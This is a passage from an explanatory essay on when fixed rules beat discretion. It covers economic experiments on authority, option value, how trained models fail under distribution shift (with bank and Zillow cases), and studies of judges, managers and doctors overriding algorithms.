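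But the person on the spot has only local information. Two plants of the same company may each hear a rumour of shortage and bid against each other for the same shipment. Hayek saw this problem and thought market prices largely solve it. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users economise without knowing whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. Companies often have no such price internally. The buyer at one plant may not know that another plant needs the copper more, so someone at the centre has to tell them. Unlike a trader, a salaried buyer who misreads the market also loses mostly the owners' money rather than their own.

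### Paying for the right to choose

Hayek's argument is about what the later decider knows. The formula also requires that the decider and the person who bears the consequences want the same thing. The standard model of what happens when they want different things comes from the economics of employment.

Simon (1951), in *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*, compared sales contracts with employment contracts. In a sales contract, the parties agree on a specific task and its price. In an employment contract, the worker accepts a wage and lets the employer choose the task later, within limits. The employer in effect buys the right to decide after seeing how circumstances turn out. Simon used a model to work out when a rational employer and worker would prefer an employment contract, and how far they would let the employer's authority extend.

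*Use and Abuse of Authority* (Bartling, Fehr and Schmidt, 2012) turned Simon's trade-off into an experiment with students in Zurich. Some played employers and others workers, and two states were equally likely. Task 1 produced a joint gain of 160 in the first state and 30 in the second. Task 2 produced 40 in the first and 160 in the second. If the parties had to fix the task beforehand, their best choice was task 2, worth 100 on average. An employer who chose after seeing the state could get 160 every time. The two quantities in the formula are therefore 160 and 100, and flexibility was worth the difference of 60.

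The experimenters added a third task that always brought the employer the most revenue but cost the worker 130. Demanding this task instead of whichever task was efficient raised the employer's revenue by 30 on average but the worker's costs by 110, so the joint gain fell to 80. An employer who demanded the third task more than three-quarters of the time would therefore eliminate the advantage of deciding later.

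In one version, the players' identities changed every round, so employers could not build reputations. Employers promised in almost every flexible offer not to demand task 3, then demanded it in about half the cases. By the arithmetic above, a flexible contract was still worth 120 on average, compared with 100 for the best fixed one. But workers earned less under flexible contracts than under fixed ones and increasingly refused them, until only about 40% of contracts were flexible. An arrangement that leaves decisions for later can be better for the two parties together and still be refused, because the party exposed to the discretion gets too little of the gain.

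When players kept the same identity for all 15 rounds, employers abused their position much less and more than 80% of contracts were flexible. In a third version, the experimenters imposed task 3 on 80% of flexible contracts. This reduced the average value of flexible contracts to at most 96, and they almost disappeared. Bartling and colleagues conclude that flexible contracts became dominant only when there were both fair-minded employers and the chance to build a reputation.

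Banning task 3 would have solved the problem in the laboratory, but the experimenters point out that a ban fails if there is another state in which task 3 is the efficient choice. A copper company could forbid its buyer to order from relatives. This would stop one abuse, but it would also rule out ordering from a cousin whose warehouse held the only copper in the region.

The experiment did not allow the parties to renegotiate once they knew the state. If they could do so at no cost, as Bartling and colleagues acknowledge, the fixed contract would give the same result as the flexible one. *Employee or Contractor?* (Raith 2023) raises a related objection to Simon. An employer who needs a database repaired this week and a website next week can hire a contractor for each job. In Raith's model, this adapts to changing needs as well as employment does, but a contractor can refuse or ask for more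 money, while an employee has agreed to be available at a known wage. Employment can even be profitable for the employer when it is inefficient, since the employer gives orders without knowing how burdensome each task is for the worker.

Raith's point matters for anyone who uses the formula to defend authority, because the gain of 60 comes from choosing after the state is known, and there may be several ways to arrange that. A company can give its buyer wide discretion, or buy copper month by month and have the owners approve each order.

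### Steps that nobody can take back

Waiting is useful only if the choice is still open when new information arrives. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) considers a government that may build in a wilderness whose future value it does not yet know. If it builds, it cannot restore the wilderness, but if it preserves the land, it can still build later. The French economist Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year.

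Suppose a government can either develop a piece of land or preserve it. Development brings 10 million a decade for two decades, a total of 20 million. Preservation brings 5 million in the first decade and, with equal chances, 2 million or 22 million in the second, depending on what biologists discover in the meantime. Preserving for both decades is worth 5 + 12 = 17 million on average, so a government that had to settle the whole plan today would build. But it can preserve now and decide again after ten years. It then builds and earns 10 million if preservation turns out to be worth 2 million, and keeps preserving if it turns out to be worth 22 million. That plan is worth 5 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 22 = 21 million on average, 1 million more than building at once.

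The ability to use the news adds 4 to the value of preserving, which economists call quasi-option value. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) shows that this is distinct from the value of the news to a government that has not yet chosen, though the two are easy to confuse. Here the news is worth only 1 to such a government, the difference between 21 and 20.

The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis lists three conditions for quasi-option value: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. If the government could restore the wilderness free of charge, it would do best to build now, collect 10, and decide about the second decade when the news came. If no biologist were looking, the government would learn nothing by waiting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, note that the original result concerned information that arrives with time,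 whether or not anyone develops the land. But people often learn only by acting. A copper company cannot find out whether a new supplier is reliable without ordering from it, so the sensible first step may be a small trial order.

In executive decisions, the value of deciding later depends more on commitments than on rules. A rigid rule that the owners can cancel at will removes few of their options, while a five-year contract removes most of them, even if a manager with full discretion signed it. Continuing discretion is most valuable just before steps that are hard to reverse, such as closing a plant, selling a patent or dismissing a skilled workforce.

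Inaction can also be irreversible. If a government delays pollution controls to learn more about a lake, the fish may die before it learns that the lake was valuable. The cost of the controls may be irreversible too, if companies have to buy equipment that has no other use. The argument then supports whichever course leaves more options open later, which may be acting early.

### Frequent and similar cases

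The example so far assumes that deciding takes the manager no time or money, but someone has to read the trade press and telephone the port. Kaplow's 1992 article focuses on these costs. Because a rule has to be written only once, while applying a standard takes work in every case, rules suit decisions that recur often and in similar form.

Suppose the owners spend $50,000 working out a purchasing rule. Applying it costs $100 an order, while deciding an order afresh costs $600. The rule saves $500 each time and pays for itself after 100 orders. A company that places 20 orders a week reaches that point in five weeks, while one that places two a year needs 50 years. If the orders vary so much that the owners need ten such rules, they break even only after 1,000 orders. A rule for rare and unusual decisions, such as whether to merge with a rival, seldom saves enough to cover the cost of writing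 it.

Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow a rule if they can easily find out beforehand what it requires, whereas they may learn what a standard requires only after they have acted. Montana had this problem in the 1990s, when it replaced its daytime speed limit with a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. According to Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation*, much litigation followed, and the state's supreme court struck down the law because drivers could not tell what it required.

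According to the same post, computers will make standards more attractive, because an app could use the weather, the road and past judgments to predict what speed a court would find reasonable. In the copper example, if software cut the cost of a fresh decision from $600 to $200, the rule would need 500 orders instead of 100 to pay for itself. But software may also make rules cheaper to write, as Casey and Niblett expect, so falling costs do not necessarily favour standards.

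### When waiting is costly

Any cost of delay reduces the value of discretion by the same amount. In the first example, perfect discretion was worth 25 more than the rule, so if waiting to learn about the smelter costs more than 25 an order, the company should fix its choice in advance. Delay might cause the company to miss a discount or leave a factory unable to plan its shifts. The warehouse supplier may also sell out before the buyer is sure, which would rule out action B.

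Keeping a decision open also burdens other people. A supplier who does not know whether orders will continue may refuse to build a new furnace. The formula leaves this out because it assumes that the manager's freedom to decide later does not affect the state of the world. Kydland and Prescott's objection starts from the fact that people act on what they expect the decision-maker to do.

In some emergencies, nobody has time to decide. On 9 August 2019, lightning struck a transmission line north of London and several generators stopped supplying power. Little more than a minute later, automatic relays disconnected over a million customers to keep the rest of the British grid from collapsing. Engineers had settled in advance how much demand to cut at each level of the grid's frequency, because a control room could not have decided in the seconds available. Once the grid was stable, operators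 had time to decide when to reconnect people, and they restored everyone's supply within about 45 minutes.

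## How trained models fail when conditions change

Owners who cannot list every circumstance in advance might use a trained model instead. But a model fitted to ten years of copper purchases is useful only if future purchases resemble those.

### Valiant's two conditions

Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, asked which concepts a machine can learn from examples in a realistic number of steps, and showed that it can learn some useful kinds. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, describes the paper as key to founding the study of learning as a problem of efficient computation. Fagan's essay on machine learning in law quotes two conditions from a later book by Valiant. There must be a regularity that the machine can detect, and the new cases must be "drawn from the same source" as the examples.

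The mathematics shows what each condition contributes. A model's error is the probability that it gives the wrong answer on a case picked at random. *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*, a section of an online textbook on artificial intelligence, calls a model approximately correct if its error is at most some small number ε. Suppose the true pattern is one of *H* candidate rules, and the computer picks any candidate that fits all *m* examples. A bad candidate, with an error above ε, fits one random example with a probability below 1 − ε, and all *m* with a probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ. The chance that any bad candidate survives is therefore less than *H*(1 − ε)ᵐ. To keep that chance below δ, it is enough to have

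*m* ≥ (ln *H* + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

Suppose the copper company records ten yes-or-no facts about each offer and wants to be 99% sure that its model is right at least 95% of the time. If a good offer is one that passes a simple checklist, with each fact required, forbidden or ignored, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible checklists, and 312 past purchases are enough. If the pattern could be anything, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible patterns, and the formula gives about 14,300 purchases. With twenty facts, it gives about 14.5 million. A regularity is therefore detectable when it is simple enough for the number of examples available.

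The formula also assumes that the examples and the new cases come independently from the same probability distribution. Suppose the model is wrong about every offer from a recycling plant and right about all others. If recyclers made 5% of past offers, its error rate is 5% and it passes the test. If they make half of next year's offers, its error rate is 50%, although neither the model nor the recyclers have changed.

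Distribution shift is the general term for a difference between a model's training conditions and the conditions in which people use it. When the mix of cases changes, as with the recyclers, engineers often call it data drift. In concept drift, the same facts come to indicate something different. For example, a purity certificate may have reliably indicated good copper until the laboratory began issuing certificates to anyone who paid.

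### Outcomes that nobody observes

Fagan uses Valiant's conditions to derive three limits on machine learning in law: small samples, people who react to the rule, and innovation. He offers them as an explanatory scheme and does not claim to have validated it.

On small samples, he cites a 2016 estimate that a machine needs about 5,000 labelled examples per category to come close to human performance, and millions to exceed it. Only 2,379 of the prisoners Wisconsin released in 2011 reoffended within three years, fewer than the 5,000 in that estimate. The estimate is now badly out of date, because developers first train models on enormous amounts of general text, and these models can often learn a new task from a handful of examples.

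A more lasting difficulty is that some outcomes can't be observed, such as what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Researchers can partly get around this by studying lenient judges, who release some of the people an algorithm rates as dangerous. But if every judge jailed all tall defendants, there would be no data on how tall defendants behave after release.

The copper company has the same gap in its records, because it never learns how the suppliers it rejected would have performed. If its model wrongly rejects every recycler, there will be no deliveries from recyclers to reveal the mistake, and the same would be true if a human buyer rejected them all.

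### People who react to the rule

Fagan imagines Wisconsin building a dam to protect 2,000 families in a valley from flooding. More families may move in because the valley is now safe, and some may leave because the dam is ugly, so the state cannot use a count taken before construction to work out how many people the dam will protect.

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas criticized the way forecasters used past data to estimate how the economy would respond to a new policy. The data came from people who had adapted to the old policy, and they might behave differently under the new one. Economists call this argument the Lucas critique.

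The usual example is inflation and unemployment. Suppose that

*u* = 5 − 0.5(*i* − *e*),

where *u* is the unemployment rate, *i* is inflation and *e* is the inflation that people expected when they agreed their wages, all in per cent. For years people expect 2%. Whenever inflation happens to reach 4%, unemployment falls to 4%, so a model trained on those years correctly associates the two. The government then decides to hold inflation at 4% permanently in order to keep unemployment low. People come to expect 4%, the bracket becomes zero, and unemployment goes back to 5%. The country now has higher inflation and nothing to show for it.

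A purchasing model can make its own data unreliable. Suppose suppliers who answered within an hour have usually delivered on time, because only well-run firms answered that quickly, so the model gives fast responders extra points. Once suppliers find out, they all install automatic replies, and a quick answer no longer predicts on-time delivery.

Economists responded to Lucas by building structural models, which represent what people want and expect. In the example, a forecaster who includes *e* gets the right answer. Fagan accepts that machine learning has helped estimate such models but argues that they too depend on stable conditions. A machine may learn that larger prison yards reduce violence. If a pandemic then leads prisoners to keep their distance voluntarily, larger yards may reduce violence much less.

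Lucas was criticising economists, but his argument applies to anyone who learns from experience. A buyer who had learned to trust quick replies could also be misled by automatic ones, at least until deliveries started arriving late.

### New variables

Innovation can break both of Valiant's conditions, since it introduces facts that are not in the data. Fagan and Levmore (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Rules, Standards, and Judicial Discretion*, use this point to respond to the expectation that AI will move the law from standards to finely tuned rules. They argue that machine learning loses its advantage when new variables appear, and that a looser standard can then do better than a precise rule. They apply the argument to bail, sentencing, and some familiar rules of corporate and contract law.

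Suppose courts begin to fit released defendants with electronic ankle monitors. A model trained before the monitors existed has no data on them, so it keeps recommending jail for people whom a monitor would stop from fleeing. A judge who applies a standard, such as "release unless the defendant is likely to abscond", can take the monitors into account as soon as courts start using them.

The judge has no data about monitors either, and has to guess how much they help. Suppose the model's estimates of risk are off by 3 percentage points for ordinary defendants and by 20 for those with monitors, while the judge's are off by 8 points for everyone. If *p* is the share of defendants with monitors, the model's average error is 3 + 17*p*. The judge's average error is lower only if *p* is above 5/17, or about 29%. A new variable that affects only a few cases is therefore a weak reason to abandon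 a good model.

Using the model for ordinary defendants and the judge for those with monitors reduces the average error to 3 + 5*p*, lower than either achieves alone, but only if someone recognises which cases are new. Fagan and Levmore favour such combinations. They expect lawmakers to overrule AI where measurement is difficult, much as judges overrule outdated precedents, and rules to prevail where measurement is easy and prediction accurate.

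### A reversal

Fagan and Levmore also warn about patterns that are real but misleading. One is Simpson's paradox, in which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) explains, an association can appear, vanish or reverse when one divides a population into groups. Suppose a city runs two programmes to help released prisoners stay out of trouble, with these results:

| | Programme A | Programme B |
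|---|---|---|
| Low-risk people | 95 of 100 succeed (95%) | 810 of 900 succeed (90%) |
| High-risk people | 540 of 900 succeed (60%) | 50 of 100 succeed (50%) |
| Everyone | 635 of 1,000 succeed (63.5%) | 860 of 1,000 succeed (86%) |

Programme A does better than Programme B with both low-risk and high-risk people. Programme B has the higher overall success rate because officials sent it most of the low-risk people, who tend to succeed in either programme.

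A model with no record of risk would predict an 86% success rate for B and 63.5% for A. These predictions would stay accurate as long as officials kept assigning people in the same way. But if officials acted on them and sent all 2,000 people to B, total successes would fall from 1,495 to 1,400, assuming the success rates within each risk group stayed the same. Sending everyone to A would instead raise the total to 1,550. Half of the 2,000 people are low-risk and half are high-risk, and across that mix A succeeds 77.5% of the time and B 70%.

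The reversal would remain even with data on another million prisoners, if they were assigned in the same proportions. Recording each person's risk would reveal it, but dividing people by risk is not always right, so someone has to know how the data came about. If officials measured risk some months into the programmes, for example, a good programme might already have moved people from the high-risk group to the low-risk one, and a comparison within groups would hide part of its benefit.

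The harm in this example begins when the officials change how they assign people. But the model was never suited to choosing between programmes, because its designers left out a necessary variable. Real failures often combine a change with a design error, and it takes some work to tell how much each contributed.

### Banks in 2020

The pandemic severely tested models that banks had trained on data from ordinary years. In a Bank of England survey in August 2020, about 35% of banks said that Covid had harmed the performance of their machine-learning models (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020, *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*). Central Banking's *Covid-19 highlighted machine learning model limits* says the survey covered 32 banks, so about eleven reported harm.

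Bholat and colleagues think the likely cause was large movements in unemployment and in mortgage forbearance (agreements that let borrowers postpone payments). Forbearance is a clear case of concept drift. In normal times, a borrower with no missed payments is probably in good financial health, but during forbearance the same record might belong to someone who had lost their job in April.

Changing conditions seem to have caused this failure, since a model well designed for 2019 can still go wrong in 2020. It is less clear how serious the failures were, because banks could describe the effect only as small or large, and the survey does not show how many loans they misjudged. The pandemic also forced banks to recalibrate their traditional statistical models, so the problem was not limited to machine learning. Half of the banks said that machine learning had become more important to their future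 operations, and none said that it had become less important.

### Zillow in 2021

Zillow, an American property website, started buying homes in 2018 to resell them. Owners applied online and quickly received a cash offer that relied on the company's pricing software. According to Fortune (2021), the chief executive, Rich Barton, said the business depended on forecasting home prices accurately three to six months ahead.

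Lambert (2022), in *Zillow's $6 billion home flipping business was a disaster*, reports that by the spring of 2021 the housing market was so overheated that Zillow's software struggled to predict prices. Lambert describes a house near Cincinnati whose owners asked for $338,500. Zillow paid $350,000, relisted it at $366,000, and sold it after three months for $329,000.

Zillow announced in November 2021 that it would close its business of buying and selling homes. It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get, and it forecast another $240 million to $265 million of losses for the following quarter (Zillow, 2021). The business lost $422 million before tax in three months, and the company planned to cut about a quarter of its workforce. Barton blamed the unpredictability of home prices, which he said far exceeded what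 Zillow had anticipated. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* reports that Zillow also closed the business because reaching a profitable size would have taken more capital than the company wanted to risk.

The market alone probably doesn't explain Zillow's losses. In *When Strength Turns Into Weakness*, a teaching case for business students, Gudigantala and Mehrotra (2024) point out that rivals who bought homes in the same way faced the same conditions, but none had comparable results. They attribute much of the difference to Zillow's own decisions.

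Zillow relied on a measure of accuracy that did not fit the task. It tested its estimates against sale prices on the day of sale and reported a median error of 2.4% for homes already on the market. That figure measures how closely the software estimated current prices. A company that resells a home months later needs to forecast the resale price, and the forecast's error is likely to grow with every month the home stays unsold.

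Zillow's pricing experts originally reviewed each bid and adjusted it for local conditions. In early 2021, to catch up with its rival Opendoor, the company also stopped them from changing the software's valuations. It sometimes bid thousands of dollars above the software's price, and it cut its fee to 1%, while Opendoor charged 5%. Inman (2021), a property news outlet, repeats an employee's claim that Zillow was buying 74% of the homes whose owners asked for an offer, although executives had wanted 50% to 60%.

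An unusually high acceptance rate should have warned the company that it might be overpaying. Suppose a buyer's estimates are 5% too high for half of all homes and 5% too low for the rest, so that the average error is zero. Owners know their own homes, so they accept the high offers and refuse the low ones, and the company overpays by 5% on every home it buys. A 5% fee would roughly cover that loss, but a 1% fee would not. This is a design error, since it would happen even in a steady market.

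Zillow is therefore weak evidence that change alone makes a trained model fail. The overheated market made the forecasts worse, but Zillow also raised its bids, lowered its fee and silenced its experts, which made each bad forecast more expensive. The experts could plausibly have prevented some of the losses, though the case does not prove it.

People at Zillow also misread the same market, independently of its software. In 2020, as Lambert recounts, the company expected the pandemic to cause a slump and halved what it charged estate agents for customer referrals, but a historic boom followed. By early 2021 the boom and a record quarterly profit had made managers confident, and they sped up purchases shortly before the losses began.

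### Retraining

Defenders of trained models reply that engineers can update them, but each update takes time. The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* concludes that banks need more continuous monitoring and validation, because one-off tests do not protect them when performance changes. Someone has to detect the shift, collect new outcomes, refit the model and test it. One can estimate how long each step takes for a copper company that places 20 orders a week.

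If recyclers suddenly make half of all offers, the company can detect the shift within days by comparing new offers with old ones. If a laboratory begins selling purity certificates, the offers look the same as before, so the company has to wait for deliveries and count the model's mistakes. Suppose mistakes rise from 5% of orders to 10%. Over 200 orders, the company should expect 20 mistakes instead of 10. An alarm set at 17 would catch the change about four times in five, and would go off by chance about 2% of the time if nothing had changed. Placing 200 orders takes ten weeks, so if copper takes six weeks to arrive, the company will have the full count after sixteen weeks. A bank that predicts whether borrowers will default within a year may have to wait a year for complete results.

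The company can collect new outcomes, starting with the 200 orders that revealed the problem. But Valiant's approach requires 312 examples to learn even a simple checklist of ten facts, so the company needs 112 more orders, which will take nearly six more weeks. It will still learn nothing about the suppliers it rejects unless it places some trial orders with them.

Engineers who refit a model have to choose how much old data to keep. Suppose certified suppliers used to fail on 5% of orders and now fail on 25%, and the company has 1,000 old orders from them and 100 new ones. Pooling all the orders gives 75 failures in 1,100, or 6.8%, which is close to the outdated 5%. Using only the new orders gives 25%, but with a margin of error of more than 8 points either way. Giving recent orders more weight is a compromise, and the best weight depends on how abruptly conditions changed, which the engineers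 may not know.

The engineers should test the new model on recent orders that they did not use to fit it. A random sample from all ten years would mostly measure how well the model handles conditions that no longer exist. Setting aside another 100 orders takes five weeks.

The whole cycle takes about half a year. If conditions change once every five years, the model is out of date about a tenth of the time, which many companies could tolerate. If they change every year, it is out of date about half the time. Retraining therefore works well for occasional changes but not for frequent ones, unless the company handles many more orders or learns the results sooner. An online shop with a million sales a day might complete the same cycle overnight.

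In *Can We Trust AI to Make Decisions?*, an excerpt in Skeptic from their 2024 book, the legal scholars Urs Gasser and Viktor Mayer-Schönberger argue that retraining also has a limit, because it needs examples of people making varied choices. As machines take over more decisions, new data increasingly record the machines' own recommendations and contain less evidence about alternatives. They note that early steam engines were less efficient than horses, so a system that compared the two on existing data would have rejected steam.

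A company can counteract this by having the model occasionally make an unusual choice, such as sending one order in fifty to an untried supplier. Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger object that the public would often not accept deliberately inferior decisions, and that random trials explore a large range of options very slowly. Their objection is strong for bail decisions, where an experiment may free a dangerous person, but much weaker for buying copper.

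A human buyer would avoid some of these delays. If a newspaper reports that the laboratory's director has confessed to selling certificates, the buyer can stop trusting them that day. AI agents that can handle unfamiliar tasks may eventually be able to do the same. Without the report, the buyer would have to learn from bad deliveries, as the model does, and might well need more than 200 of them if nobody was counting them.

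In March 2020 any loan officer could tell that the old data had become unreliable, months before defaults could confirm it, but it was harder to know what to use instead. An officer who expected mass unemployment to cause mass defaults would have overlooked the effect of wage subsidies and payment holidays.

People can also stop using a model long before they know how to fix it. According to Gudigantala and Mehrotra, Zillow briefly stopped buying homes when the pandemic began. In the second quarter of 2021, it bought 3,805 homes and sold only 2,086. This was a visible sign of trouble, but Zillow bought another 9,680 homes in the third quarter.

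## How well people use the power to depart from a rule

People sometimes know something that a rule or a model leaves out. The American psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula.

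In a 1957 article, Meehl imagined a formula that gave someone a 90% chance of going to the cinema, and he explained why it left out broken legs. They are so rare that a sociologist might collect 750 cases without finding one. An observer can still recognise a broken leg as a real exception the first time it happens, because everyone knows that it keeps people from moving about, which they must do to get to the cinema. A copper buyer who sees a supplier's smelter burning on the morning news can recognise an exception in the same way.

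A broken leg is also unusual because a doctor can confirm it with near certainty and it almost settles the question by itself. A buyer who thinks a supplier's director sounded evasive on the phone has a much weaker clue, though it may feel just as compelling. Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared clinicians with formulas, and the formula did at least as well in all but one. He concluded that practitioners should overrule a formula very rarely.

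Dawes, Faust and Meehl argued in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, so their wrong corrections outnumber their right ones. In one study they describe, clinicians used test results to identify progressive brain damage. A simple rule classified 83% of cases correctly. Experienced clinicians managed 58% on their own and 75% when they could also see the rule's answer, so they would have done better by following the rule every time.

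### People against formulas

*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies that compared how accurately people and formulas predicted the same outcomes in health or behaviour, such as medical diagnoses and academic results. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were clearly more accurate in 63 studies, people were more accurate in 8, and the two were roughly equal in the other 65. Training and experience made little difference. People did worse relative to the formulas when they had interviewed the person concerned, which counts against the view that direct contact with a case improves judgement.

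These studies show that human judgement seldom beats a formula that costs much less to apply, but not that it is usually bad, since nearly half of the comparisons were ties. The studies mostly compare a person working alone with a formula working alone, whereas a manager with discretion can often look at the formula's answer first.

Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, made a similar comparison on a much larger scale, using bail decisions in New York City. A bail judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the defendant until trial. The researchers trained a model on cases from 2008 to 2013 to predict which defendants would fail to return to court. They estimated that letting the model choose whom to release could have cut missed court appearances by up to 24.7% with no more people jailed, or cut the share of defendants jailed by up to 41.9%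 with no more missed appearances.

A second model, trained just to imitate the judges using only the facts on file, did better than the judges themselves. The judges also saw things that were not on file, such as a defendant's manner in court, and on average these seem to have made their predictions worse.

### Judges who can overrule a score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who received an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain each defendant and could overrule it for any reason. Their data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm added up points for facts such as a defendant's age at first arrest and number of pending charges, and recommended detaining about 16% of defendants. Judges overruled 12% of its recommendations to release and 54%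 of its recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

A judge who jails more people will see less misconduct, but that may reflect strictness rather than skill, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of the 80 miss a court date or commit a new offence, a misconduct rate of 20%. The researchers would then estimate the misconduct rate if the court had instead released the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores from the algorithm. If 14 of those would have misbehaved, or 17.5%, the judge's choices raised misconduct by 2.5 percentage points. To estimate how defendants the judge had jailed would have behaved, the researchers used outcomes from judges who released nearly everyone with similar scores. This works because the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random.

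Judges' overrides of the algorithm raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and nearly 70% would have done at least as well by choosing at random.

The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overruled it about as often as the other judges, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so the difference probably came from how they used facts the algorithm left out. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and finances, while the weaker judges gave more to characteristics such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses, which do little to predict risk. The two groups had similar years of experience, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

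*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, treats this explanation as suggestive because 62 judges is a small sample. The result still matters for claim (3) because it shows that some people can improve on a good algorithm by using what they know.

Letting only skilled people overrule an algorithm is difficult because they are hard to identify. Angelova and colleagues could estimate how many judges were skilled more reliably than they could identify them, because each judge had too few cases. A company would face the same difficulty. Suppose its software picks copper suppliers who fail on 10% of orders, and a gifted buyer cuts this to 7% on the orders where he overrules it. The company would need about 700 overrides to have an 80% chance of distinguishing him from a buyer who adds nothing, at the usual 5% significance level. If he places 20 orders a week and overrules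 the software on 18% of them, that will take almost four years. By then, conditions may have changed enough to make his record a poor guide.

### Managers, doctors and college advisers

Hiring is closer to ordinary executive work. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, such as data entry and call-centre work. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whom they liked. New employees stayed about 15% longer after the test was introduced. The researchers counted an exception when a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one was available. Among managers with similar applicants, those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner.

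Some of these managers might have been choosing people who would work faster and leave earlier, but the researchers found no sign of this in their data on hourly output. A more serious concern is that nobody assigned managers to applicants at random. The researchers allowed for differences between locations, but a manager in a difficult branch might make more exceptions and also lose more staff, without one causing the other.

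The medical evidence is mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite research by Abaluck and co-authors, who found that most departures from guidelines for treating atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, had no measurable justification, and that many doctors did no better than chance. Angelova and colleagues also cite Finkelstein and co-authors, who found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people do. Doctors presumably take care over their own families, so these departures may reflect real knowledge, though they could also reflect overconfidence.

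The results from college advising are more encouraging. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) analyses a trial at Georgia State University that began with 1,037 first-year students in 2016. About half received intensive advising, in which software flagged students at risk and specially trained advisers decided what to do. After six years, their graduation rate was 7 percentage points higher than that of students with ordinary advisers. Georgia State was the only one of eleven institutions in the wider trial with significant benefits.

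This result does not show how much was due to the advisers' judgement rather than the software or the extra attention. The researchers therefore looked at the logs of 5,269 meetings, in which five advisers recorded which of 20 listed actions they had taken, such as telling a student to see an instructor or correct a class schedule. They tested whether each type of action was related to students' later results even among students who looked alike in the data available to an algorithm. Five types were, and from this the researchers estimate that two-thirds of the advisers' actions were plausibly "expertly targeted".

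Passing the test is necessary for expertise but does not prove it. Suppose advisers tell students to see an instructor mainly after hearing that they failed an exam. The advice would be related to poor results even if it had no effect. Advice that helped everyone would also pass, even if advisers gave it at random. The advisers' notes do show that they considered information the software lacked about money troubles, career plans and family circumstances. But the researchers did not have the software's past risk predictions, so they could not compare them with the advisers' choices.

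Advisers may also have an easier task than judges. They meet a student repeatedly and can ask questions, while bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city usually decided from a report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. An adviser's mistake often does little harm. For example, a student who did not need a careers appointment loses an hour.

### People working with AI

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone. The combination tended to outperform the better of the two when that was the person, and to underperform it when that was the AI. It also tended to underperform in decision tasks and outperform in tasks that involved creating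 something, though few of the experiments tested creation tasks.

Most of the AI systems in these experiments are now obsolete, so the average results are less useful than the pattern. If combining a person with an AI system improves performance mainly when the person is better than the system, a person's corrections will help in fewer tasks as AI improves. The exceptions would be tasks where people know things the system cannot find out.

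Doctors have since taken part in trials with large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors difficult cases. Those who could consult GPT-4 scored 76%, and those who used only conventional sources scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points more than the doctors without it. The doctors who could consult GPT-4 often did not use its answers when they were better than their own.

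Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested the opposite mistake with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed AI training. All of them could see a chatbot's recommendations, but the researchers had put errors into some of the recommendations shown to half of the doctors. That group's diagnostic accuracy was about 73%, compared with 85% for the others. Both trials used written cases and models that companies have since replaced. A better model would make fewer errors for doctors to catch, but there is no clear reason why doctors would get better at catching them.

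More information may not improve decisions by itself. Angelova and colleagues cite an experiment by Agarwal and co-authors in which AI predictions did not make radiologists more accurate on average unless they also received the patient's background information. One possible reason is the way people combine estimates. According to Schechtman and colleagues, research by Balakrishnan and co-authors found that people often blend their own estimate with the algorithm's, so they rely on the algorithm too much when they know something important and too little when they do not. The observer in Meehl's example would make this mistake by lowering the chance of a cinema visit from 90% to 50%.

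### Automation bias and required oversight

Many governments allow officials to use algorithms provided a person can correct them. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made by machines alone, 14 emphasised that officials keep their discretion, and 7 called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that people cannot reliably provide the protection these documents assume.

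One reason is automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system and check less for oneself. People may fail to act because the system gave no warning, or follow its advice despite evidence that it is wrong. Green cites a trial of live facial recognition in London, in which police officers judged the computer's matches correct three times as often as they were. In Detroit, police arrested a man solely because of a match that was clearly wrong.

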